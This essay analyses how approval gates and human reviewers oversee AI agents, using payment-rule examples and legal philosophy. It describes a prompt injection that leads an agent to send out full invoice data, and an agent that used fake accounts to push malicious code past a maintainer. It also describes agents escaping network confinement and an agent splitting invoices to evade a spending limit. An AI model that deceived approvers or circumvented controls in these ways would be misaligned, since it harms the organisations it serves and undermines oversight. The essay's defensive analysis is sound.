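An approver can sometimes see the whole action and still lack the fact that makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.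 The request is wrong only because of how the agent made the file, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't mention.

To find out what reviewers need to see, the researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and collected 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but joined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence. For the auditor's file, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the user's instruction.

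| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

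Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and a further 8.3 points lower when the screen stated the consequence. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated this second difference at −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so it could be chance. With only 20 people using each screen, the study was too small to settle whether stating the consequence works better than showing the full log.

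Better information also raised the share of legitimate requests that reviewers wrongly refused, from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the consequence stated. That increase looks acceptable in the study, where half of the requests were unsafe. If only 10 in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would prevent about three wrong approvals and cause about 58 more wrong refusals. A company might still accept that for large payments, but it would not be worthwhile for cartons.

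Reviewers would probably approve a larger share of unsafe requests if such requests were rare. When every other request is unsafe, they have good reason to stay alert, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command, approved it 86.4% of the time, far more often than even the worst-informed volunteers here. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation. The volunteers were also unpaid, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

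Even with the consequence stated, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Stating it made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of those requests whether they were given the log or the consequence. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

A summary also gives the reviewer something new to trust. Here the summary came from a monitor that recorded what the agent did and ignored the agent's own account. The researchers also tested this monitor as an automatic gate. The volunteers saw accurate statements, but Hossain and colleagues warn that people could rely too much on a confident but wrong summary, and they propose an experiment with deliberately false ones. The false display in the Bybit theft was a summary of this kind.

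### Pressure, and a refusal that held

An approver can be alert and well informed, believe that the answer is no, and still say yes. Suppose the manager has refused a payment, and each time the agent repeats the request there is a 5% chance that she gives in. If the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that she gives in at least once in 20 attempts. Independence is a simplifying assumption, since a real manager might become more stubborn with each attempt, or more tired. A human colleague would be embarrassed to keep asking after the third attempt, but an agent can easily ask 20 times.

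None of these experiments measured that kind of yielding, because Anthropic's testers and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers answered each request once, and no agent came back to argue with a refusal. The incident of July 2026 comes closer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise run by the institute, in which AI agents had internet access and some of the developers' safety filters were off. One agent went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The approver in such a project is its maintainer, who looks after it and decides which changes to accept. The agent pressed the maintainer for approval and used false identities to make it look as if other people supported the change, but the maintainer refused.

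Reuters (2026) identified a bystander who had helped as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir had noticed the change and posted a public warning. Two accounts replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Both belonged to the agent, which Demir took for a human hacker. He told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then checked his suspicion with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by the warning. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change for security reasons.

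The second account added pressure beyond the arguments in the replies, because someone has some reason to doubt himself when two strangers independently tell him he is mistaken. Here one requester controlled both accounts, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single opinion. Demir got past this by consulting a chatbot that the agent did not control. It came from the same developer as the model behind the agent, but it had no stake in the argument.

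This case also supports using human approvers. A mechanical rule that accepted any change endorsed by two accounts would have let the code in, because the agent could create accounts. Demir and the maintainer could use information that no rule required. A passer-by could raise a doubt, check it elsewhere, and bring it back to the person who had to decide, whereas the payment gate has no input for such a warning.

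AISI credited human judgment and ordinary good practice with stopping the worst outcomes, but added that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The agent that failed in this episode might have succeeded with a less careful maintainer, and a more capable agent might make a better attempt.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often people refuse. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, under conditions that differ from public use of these models. It could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A successful deception might never be discovered outside a test whose organisers can read every step the agent took, so the known cases may make approvers look better than they are.

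The circumstances may also explain part of the success. Anthropic's testers had a task to finish and a stream of prompts in the way, whereas the maintainer had a specific warning to consider and Demir could take time to check. Nobody had assigned Demir to review the change. He had chosen to examine the project to improve his portfolio after more than 20 failed internship applications.

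## The gap between what a rule permits and what it is for

Suppose the company goes back to its fixed rule, which allows any payment of up to £10,000 to a listed supplier. The purchasing agent requests a payment of £48,000 to a listed manufacturer for a sorting machine, and the gate blocks it. The agent then asks the manufacturer to split the bill into five invoices of £9,600, and the gate releases all five payments.

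Every figure the agent gave was true, and the gate worked as designed. The company still spent a large sum without any manager's considered consent, which the managers had set up the gate to prevent.

### Two sets that do not match

If R is again the set of requests that the rule permits and P the set that its purpose permits, the specification gap is all the wrong approvals and all the wrong refusals together,

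(R ∖ P) ∪ (P ∖ R),

where R ∖ P (everything in R that is not in P) holds the wrong approvals and P ∖ R the wrong refusals. The gap disappears only if R and P are the same set.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines a "policy gap" in almost the same way. The paper studies agents that handle customer service under a written policy. It compares the specified policy, which is what the written instructions permit, with the required policy, which is what the organisation needs. The gap is the set of all state-action pairs on which the two policies disagree. An action is a concrete step, such as cancelling a particular reservation with a refund. The state is everything else that bears on whether the step is valid, including database records and the conversation so far.

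A single payment of £9,600 to the manufacturer could be acceptable, so if R and P describe requests only by payee and amount, none of the five invoices looks wrong. If they also include the state, such as earlier payments, the fifth payment is clearly in R but not in P, because the company has already paid £38,400 for the same machine. Arguably even the first payment was wrong, since the agent had already planned the other four. That plan is also part of the state, though the gate has no record of it.

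Choi and colleagues mostly describe the opposite problem, in which an agent refuses something it should grant. All three types of gap in their study have this effect. One airline policy offers compensation to certain customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. An agent that follows it literally gives nothing to a delayed customer who is content to keep her booking. A shop's policy lets customers exchange an item for a different version of the same product, so an agent refuses to replace a broken chair with an identical one. In the £48,000 case, the rules permitted something they should have prevented, and a requester has more reason to look for gaps of that kind.

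### Bugs and bypasses

A gate has a bug if its software does not apply the rule as written. For example, payment software that stops reading a number at the comma might read £48,000 as £48 and release a payment the rule forbids. In a bypass, the action never reaches the gate, as when an agent finds the password to the bank account and pays the manufacturer directly.

An investigator has found a specification gap, rather than one of these faults, if the request reached the gate, the gate returned the result that the written rule requires, and the payment still defeated the rule's purpose. The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A programmer can find the comma error by comparing the software with the rule, and a new password shuts the agent out of the account, but neither repair would stop the five invoices. Testing the software against the rule would not reveal them, because the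 rule allows a payment of £9,600.

Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents. In what they call an execution failure, the agent breaks the written policy, perhaps because it overlooked a clause. In an alignment failure, it follows the policy but does something the organisation did not want. To find alignment failures, they took tasks that four leading language models consistently failed and examined each one, partly by hand, to see whether the policy caused the failure, since the models could also have failed because the task was hard.

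A bypass can be hard to distinguish from a gap in the rule. If the agent signs a lease that commits the company to £48,000, the lease bypasses the payment gate because no payment reaches it that day. A manager might reasonably call this a gap instead, because the company mistakenly wrote a rule about payments when it cared about commitments. Which description fits depends on whether one is examining the gate alone or all of the company's controls.

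### Splitting, and the American law on cash deposits

Splitting a payment gets around any limit that applies to each request separately. Under a £10,000 limit, moving £48,000 takes at least five payments. Lowering the limit to £1,000 raises that to 48, which would annoy a clerk but take an automated purchasing agent almost no effort.

US banking law has the same problem. Banks must report large cash deposits, and the threshold is $10,000, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. Someone who wants to avoid the report can split the cash into smaller deposits, a practice nicknamed "smurfing".

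In 1986 Congress made it an offence to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. Lowering the threshold instead would have produced more reports and smaller deposits. The new section of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, also makes it an offence to attempt this or help someone else to do it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender was breaking another federal law at the same time or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

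One person can therefore commit a crime by making the same deposits that another person makes legally. A café owner who banks $9,600 every Friday because that is what the café took in that week has done nothing wrong under this section. Someone who splits $48,000 in cash into five deposits of $9,600 to avoid the report has broken the law, even if he earned the money honestly, because the basic offence does not depend on where the cash came from.

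The law deals with the gap by considering a fact that the numerical rule leaves out, but a bank's computer cannot determine that fact from the amounts alone. Investigators and courts have to infer it, and they listen to the depositor's explanation, so this part of the law leaves room for persuasion that a fixed number does not. It also works mainly by punishing people afterwards and deterring others, as tax law does with some forms of avoidance, whereas a payment gate has to approve or block a payment before the money leaves.

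The company's records are better evidence of why the agent was making five payments than the agent's own explanation, which a gate that cannot be persuaded has to ignore. They show a refused request for £48,000, followed by five requests to pay the same firm that add up to exactly that sum. The records are not conclusive, since the manufacturer might have suggested instalments for its own reasons. And if the agent was just trying different forms of the purchase until one passed, it may be unclear what it would mean to say that it intended to evade the limit.

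### Other causes of a gap

Splitting exploits a rule that checks each part separately when its purpose concerns the total. In other cases the steps are of different kinds, and a running total would not reveal the problem. Suppose another of the company's rules lets the agent cancel an order and choose which account receives the refund. The agent pays £9,000 to a listed supplier, cancels the order, and sends the refund to a firm that no manager has heard of. The rules permit each step, but together the steps move the company's money to an unlisted firm.

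A rule can also depend on something the requester can change. The payment gate treats a place on the approved list as evidence that the managers trust a firm. If the company also has the agent tidy its supplier records, the agent can enter an unlisted plumber as a branch of a listed builder, and the plumber's next invoice will pass. The agent might do this to get a burst pipe mended rather than to steal, but the list would still no longer be evidence of which firms the managers trust.

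People who write lists of forbidden actions often miss other ways to cause the same harm. A rule for a coding agent might block the command that deletes a file but allow one that overwrites it with nothing, which also destroys the contents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that such lists are often easy to get around and that none of the enforcement mechanisms it covers deals with mistakes in writing the policy. A list of permitted options, such as approved suppliers, avoids this weakness because it allows only what it names, but it also excludes every good supplier that nobody has added.

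Finally, a rule that fits its purpose when the managers write it may stop fitting later because circumstances change, even if no requester exploits it. If new owners take over a listed supplier and start billing for goods that they never send, the gate will keep paying. If the price of cartons rises until an ordinary order costs £10,400, the gate will refuse a purchase that the managers always meant to allow.

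Choi and colleagues instead sort gaps by the flaw in the wording. The rule's writer may have given a few examples that the agent takes as a complete list, left out an exception, or made one thing depend on something unrelated. Their scheme is more useful for editing a policy, while sorting by cause is more useful for predicting what a requester will do.

### Language, foresight or generality

A company that finds a gap in a rule might blame unclear wording, a failure to think ahead, or the decision to use a general rule at all, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the rule's generality is the problem, clearer drafting would not help, but giving someone the power to make exceptions might. Philosophers have been arguing about what causes such gaps since long before machines applied rules.

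In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that this gap arises because every law is general, and on some matters no general statement is correct. A lawgiver who must still make a rule chooses what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in others. Aristotle therefore attributed the defect to the subject matter, human action, rather than to the lawgiver. In an exceptional case, he thought, the right course is to correct the law as the lawgiver would have done if present. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of each stone.

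Foresight matters less in his argument. He says the lawgiver would have provided for the exceptional case if he had thought of it, which implies that more foresight would have covered it. But he also thinks some matters vary too much for any law to settle, however long the lawgiver thinks.

Aristotle's lawgiver can accept a law that is right in most cases as long as the exceptions arise by chance. An approval gate can't rely on chance when the requester chooses what to submit. If one in a thousand ordinary purchases happens to fall into a gap in the rules, a thousand requests from clerks will produce about one wrong approval. But an agent that has discovered the gap can make every large purchase fall into it.

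The same chapter describes an equitable person, who does not insist on his rights when that would harm others and who takes less than his due even when the law is on his side. An employee who notices the five-invoice trick and doesn't use it is equitable. The company would like its agent to be equitable too, but the gate cannot check whether it is. An equitable approver would have to listen to the details of each case, so a requester could again mislead or persuade her.

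The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a penumbra of debatable cases. A judge can simply apply the rule in the core, but in the penumbra she has to consider what it ought to cover. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who Hart thought had studied too many difficult appeals and so underestimated how often a rule settles the matter.

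Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, adds an idea from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected happens. J.L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that passes every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. The language fails because nobody foresaw such a case, so no drafter could have prevented the failure by choosing a better word.

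Software has no penumbra when it applies a rule, because it has to return an answer. A programmer who coded the park rule would have to settle in advance the judge's doubt about whether a bicycle counts. The payment rule needs even less interpretation, because £9,600 is less than £10,000 and the manufacturer is on the list. The five payments fall within the core of the rule, so clearer wording of the same rule would not have stopped them.

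The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller denied that words alone could fix even the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), he imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it is an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because everyone can see roughly what the rule is for. Whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians, a noisy car has to stay out.

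Fuller's other example shows a specification gap in both directions. A law imposes a $5 fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Read literally, the law applies to the passenger but not to the man with the blanket. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and his argument implies that she would not.

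On Fuller's view, a gate that only matches numbers and names cannot work out what its rule requires, even in the easy cases. It gives the right answer only when the numbers and names happen to fit the rule's purpose. Schauer objects that the truck example works only if words carry some meaning before anyone asks about their purpose, which Fuller denies. The example is troubling only because a truck plainly is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. In cases like the truck, Schauer writes, "our language does not fail us but our law does". That describes the five invoices better than Fuller's account does, because everyone at the company can agree on what the rule permits and also agree that it permitted the wrong thing.

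Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, had already traced this kind of failure to generality. He describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for some justification. A minimum driving age of 16 stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive. It keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. The age limit is precise and legislators know about both errors when they vote, so the errors come from the rule's generality rather than from vague language or poor foresight.

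Schauer calls a prohibition over-inclusive where it catches too much and under-inclusive where it catches too little. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule is over-inclusive when it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and under-inclusive when it lets in a bear. At an approval gate, the first error is a wrong refusal and the second a wrong approval. Schauer remarks that admitting the guide dog seems a smaller use of authority than stretching the rule to cover the bear, but adds that this depends on which official errors one fears more. At a payment gate there is reason to reverse that ranking, because making an exception to a refusal releases money, and an agent will argue for that exception.

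Schauer argues that a decision-maker who departs from a rule whenever she can see that it gives the wrong result is treating it as a rule of thumb. A generalisation becomes a rule only when people follow it even where it fails to serve its justification. He also describes a position in between, in which she looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule among her reasons. A manager who worked this way would sometimes enforce the £10,000 limit when it seemed pointless, but an agent could still convince her that today's purchase was important enough to justify an exception. An unpersuadable gate is at the far end of Schauer's scale, because no argument about the rule's purpose can change its decision.

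Schauer's main defence of accepting bad results is that rules allocate power. A police officer with orders to ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed is dangerous. If her orders are to "ensure safe driving", she decides both. Following a clear rule sometimes produces a bad result, but it keeps judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting the rule to suit what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is best. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often and how badly those people would be wrong, compared with the rule.

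When a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, American courts have sometimes followed the purpose and sometimes the wording. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority accepted that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but ruled against him. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" as written, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. Courts can choose between these approaches case by case, but the people who set up an automated gate have to choose one in advance for every request it will receive.

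### Whose purpose counts

All of this assumes that the rule has a purpose somebody could state, which a sceptic might doubt. The finance director may have wanted the £10,000 limit to stop fraud, while the operations manager wanted small orders to go through without paperwork and the owners wanted to hold down spending. Fuller's park has the same difficulty. Quiet and safety are both reasons to keep out a noisy car, but only safety is a reason to keep out a silent electric one. The citizens who object to the truck may think the rule exists to keep the park beautiful.

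As Schauer points out, a purpose has further purposes behind it. The company limits payments so that a manager considers large ones, which helps it avoid waste and so make a profit. If P is defined as profit, the agent can argue that the five invoices served P very well because the sorting machine will pay for itself within a year, and it might be right about the machine. P therefore has to be defined as the rule's immediate purpose, which is that a manager considers large spending. Otherwise, any argument about what is good for the company becomes an argument about P. Under the narrower definition, the agent can give a manager its forecast as a reason to consent, but it still needs her consent.

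Even the immediate purpose of a rule depends on who has the authority to state it. Choi and colleagues built their tests for policy gaps from τ-Bench, a set of tasks for customer-service agents. Under an airline's written policy in τ-Bench, travel insurance covers a full refund when a customer cancels for health or weather reasons. But in the answer key for one task, the agent cancels insured flights for other reasons. Choi and colleagues treat the answer key as the required policy and infer that the written one was too narrow. They acknowledge that people normally treat such a mismatch as an error in the answer key and correct it to match the policy. An insurance company would probably agree with that correction, especially since one of the tasks they added involves a customer who has merely changed her plans. Their formula can be used to identify a gap only after someone has decided which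 of the two policies is the real one.

A rule's purpose can also be hard to determine. Schauer distinguishes the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law from the purpose its drafters had in mind. The drafters may have had different purposes in mind, and after some years nobody can check. Reasonable readers are easier to consult, but they also disagree about what a law is for.

A company can find out what a limit is for more easily than a court can with an old statute, because the managers who set the limit may still work there. They can write down its purpose and sort a few dozen sample requests into acceptable and unacceptable. They should do both before the agent has a particular purchase to defend, since an agent that can argue for a payment can also argue about what the managers must have meant by the limit. Aristotle's test of asking what the lawgiver would say if he were present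 is less reliable when the agent has already been talking to the managers.

Some cases are clear even when people disagree about a rule's purpose. Buying a £48,000 machine on five invoices defeats the aim of stopping fraud, because nobody checked the purchase. It also defeats the aim of controlling spending, and the operations manager never wanted the shortcut for anything so large. Other cases will remain in dispute, and a count of errors has to allow for them. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 released payments and finds six that no manager would defend and 20 on which the managers disagree. The rate of wrong approvals is then between 0.6% and 2.6%. A decision by someone with authority over the rule's purpose would narrow that range, but further study of the gate would not.

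The same disagreement is one reason to have a fixed rule. Managers who cannot agree on why the company limits payments can still agree on a £10,000 limit and a list of names, so they don't have to repeat the argument for every invoice. But they will have to return to it when they try to repair the rule. The finance director might propose applying the limit to each supplier's monthly total. The operations manager would point out that the third carton order of the month would bring the packaging firm's total to £12,600, and the gate would block it.

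## Whether better-written rules can close the gap

The finance director could answer the operations manager by exempting cartons from the monthly total. The agent could then ask the packaging firm to buy the next machine and supply it as part of a carton order. The director could then write a rule about what the firm may supply, and the agent could look for another firm. Each amendment deals with a trick somebody has already thought of, and it isn't obvious that they would ever end.

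One argument that better-written rules can never close the gap has three premises. The first is that people never write a purpose down in full, so every rule leaves something out. The second is that a gate has information about only part of the situation, so it could not apply the whole purpose even if somebody wrote it down. The third is that a capable requester searches for whatever gap remains. If all three are true, some gap always remains and a requester eventually uses it. But each premise holds for some purposes and fails for others, and the argument does not show how much harm the remaining gap can do.

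### What drafters leave out

Lawyers and economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people can rarely write one. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean the seller to deliver even after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

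The drafters may not have thought of hurricanes, or may have decided that a clause about them wasn't worth the cost of writing. They leave out some facts because no court could verify them at a reasonable cost. Sometimes they leave a term open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate it or let a court settle it when more is known. The managers who wrote the £10,000 rule could have left the gap for any of these reasons. With more thought, they might have foreseen split invoices, but the gate still could not have verified what the agent was planning when it made the first payment.

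Contracts work despite their omissions because courts and customs fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot ignores it, because vases don't affect its reward. The person walks round it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and that she would feel ashamed. Avoiding the vase is an implied term of her contract. The payment gate's rule has no implied terms, so the gate would approve an invoice split to get round the £10,000 limit, which a clerk would understand to be forbidden.

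A general instruction to avoid damage would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed. They call errors in specifying an AI system's reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

A reward function is harder to write than a gate's rule, though, because it has to score every outcome, while the rule only has to forbid some actions. "Never pay a firm that isn't on this list" is complete if that is all the managers want. People can fully specify some narrow purposes like this one, but not "a manager's considered consent".

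### How much an omission can cost

An omission from the rules does harm mainly when an agent depletes what was left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to show when an agent will do this.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, …, s_L), one for each attribute that a person values. Her utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the machine reaches that limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The machine maximises a proxy for U that rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and doesn't depend on the rest.

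If the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove the stronger result that, for any level of utility, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually push the person's utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

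Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement, it scores highest by raising those two to about 7.1 each and leaving the others at zero, so utility falls to about 14.1. Utility falls no further because, under this formula, the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

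The unlimited loss therefore depends on omitting an attribute whose minimum value is very low. The proof also assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) The machine must also keep maximising the same proxy, with nobody correcting it.

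Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine has to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain in the proxy can be a real gain. But engineers would have to protect many things that nobody has written down. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, which works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

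The theorem is about what an agent maximises, whereas a gate's rule limits what the agent can do. In the model's terms, a spending cap sets a minimum for the company's bank balance, so the theorem's result need not hold for money. The cap sets no minimum for anything else, so an agent that maximises savings might still bargain so hard that the company loses its best suppliers.

A small mistake in the objective can also have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward, M, by reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If someone mistakenly attaches a reward of M/20 to an intermediate state on the way to the goal, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay in that state indefinitely, because earning M/20 at every step gives a higher average than earning M once in a long while.

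### What a gate can observe

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a precise version of the premise that a gate has only part of the relevant information. It considers mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. These mechanisms have no information about what the system will do later or what it might have done instead.

Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if each run of the system passes or fails on its own, any failure shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens.

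A daily cap on payments is a safety property, because it fails at one identifiable payment, which the gate can block. "Every supplier that we pay eventually delivers" is not a safety property, because it never definitely fails at any point, since the goods might still arrive later. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until he has served her, but if he stops working, the monitor cannot make him start again.

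A rule with a deadline, such as "the supplier delivers within seven days", fails at a definite moment, but the gate still can't enforce it, because halting the system doesn't stop time from passing. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can also suppress a step or insert steps of their own, and shows that they enforce a wider range of policies. A company could use such a monitor to hold a payment back and return the money if no delivery record arrives by Friday, which would protect the money but not get the cartons delivered.

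A gate also cannot determine whether "this purchase serves the firm," but for a different reason. Suppose two companies have identical payment records and each has bought a sorting machine. One uses it every day, while the other has never taken it out of its crate. Only the first company's purchase served the firm, but a gate that has only the payment records must give both the same answer, however good its software is.

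The company can give the gate more inputs. A gate that has production schedules, for example, could reject the purchase of a sorting machine for a warehouse that has nothing to sort. Each reliable input lets the gate distinguish cases that it used to treat alike. But someone has to record the information, and that may be the agent. Some of what the managers care about also has not happened yet, such as whether next year's orders will justify the machine.

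### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People sometimes cite this theorem as proof that no gate could check whether an agent behaves well.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a program squares numbers. Take any program A, and write a new program that first runs A and then squares the number it receives. The new program squares numbers only if A finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do that in every case.

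The theorem rules out any checker that is right about every program, but engineers can still check many particular programs. They can require programmers to write in a restricted form or supply a proof with the code. They can also use a cautious checker that refuses whatever it cannot verify, which means it never approves a bad program but does refuse some good ones.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a payment request, because the request is not a program and comparing £4,200 with £10,000 takes one finite calculation. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent asks to run code, as in the "python3 setup.py" prompt that Zhong and colleagues found. No gate can determine what every such file will do, but it can refuse unfamiliar code, or let the code run and check each action. The theorem also doesn't apply to whether a sorting machine is a good investment, because that question isn't about what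 a program does.

### A requester that searches

No theorem can settle whether requesters will search for gaps, because that depends on their behaviour. An agent that can finish its work within the rules has little reason to look for a way round them, but a refusal gives it one. The company cannot know how hard a particular agent will search, so it should assume that the agent will find any gap that exists. Searching doesn't create gaps, though. A gate with a £20,000 cap will refuse a £21,000 payment however many times the agent tries.

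*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google and other companies and universities, considers the objection that a capable agent will break the gate itself. It discusses a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal training and testing with some safeguards off. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the agents could still use a service for fetching software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf. The paper attributes the escape to these weaknesses in the setup and denies that it proves confinement impossible.

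The paper also claims that explicit rules have an advantage. Narrowing a rule never reopens a gap that an earlier version closed, as long as the software works and the rule's terms keep their meaning. A company that tightens its rule after each incident therefore makes lasting progress against wrong approvals, though wrong refusals may increase.

Widening a rule is less predictable, as Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show with an example about deleting files that applies equally well to payments. Suppose an agent has one allowance for a single payment to a plumber and another for a single payment to an electrician, and the gate uses the first allowance that fits. A manager then extends the plumber's allowance to cover either of them. If the agent pays the electrician first, it uses up that allowance, so the gate will wrongly refuse a payment to the plumber and wrongly approve a second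 payment to the electrician.

The researchers built a checker for such amendments and tested it on 51 they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of actions working and none of the 30 that broke one. But an amendment can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of times an agent may send a report breaks no legitimate work, yet it permits an unwanted second copy.

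### Limiting harm without judging it

The best reply to the argument that gaps always remain is that a rule can limit harm without identifying it. Suppose the managers stop trying to define considered consent and replace the £10,000 limit with a cap of £20,000 on each day's total payments. The most that the company can pay out in 30 days is

30 × £20,000 = £600,000.

That limit holds whether the agent is honest, confused or under a thief's control. Splitting an invoice doesn't raise it, because the cap applies to the total. The gate can enforce the cap without working out what the agent is trying to do, provided that the running total is correct, all money leaves through the gate, and nobody is willing to raise the cap when the agent asks.

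The 30 days stand for the time it takes someone to notice a problem. If a bookkeeper reviews the payments once a week and can stop the agent, the maximum falls to £140,000. Halving the time between reviews lowers the limit on losses as much as halving the cap does, and it doesn't block any honest payments. But the bookkeeper has to recognise a bad payment, so this brings back a human approver, although one who acts after the payment is made.

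The cap also blocks a legitimate £25,000 invoice, even if the company has spent nothing all week. And it lets the agent buy the £48,000 sorting machine in three instalments over three consecutive days. If the managers only want to limit payments to £20,000 a day, the cap never wrongly approves a payment. But if they still want to consider large purchases before the company commits to them, the cap only slows the agent down.

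Caps work best on harms that add up in units a computer can count. But a £100 deposit can commit the company to a five-year lease, and a limit of one deletion a day doesn't help if the first deletion destroys the only copy of the customer database. For harms like these, the only safe allowance may be zero, in which case the gate must also refuse every honest request of that kind. The maximum loss may also be more than the company can bear, since a small firm could go bankrupt long before it lost £600,000.

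### Refusing whatever no rule allows

Drafters also have to decide how the gate handles requests that their rules don't mention. An omission can lead to a wrong approval if the gate allows whatever no rule forbids, or to a wrong refusal if it denies by default, refusing whatever no rule allows. The policy language from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues denies data flows by default, and a rule that denies a transfer overrides any rule that allows it.

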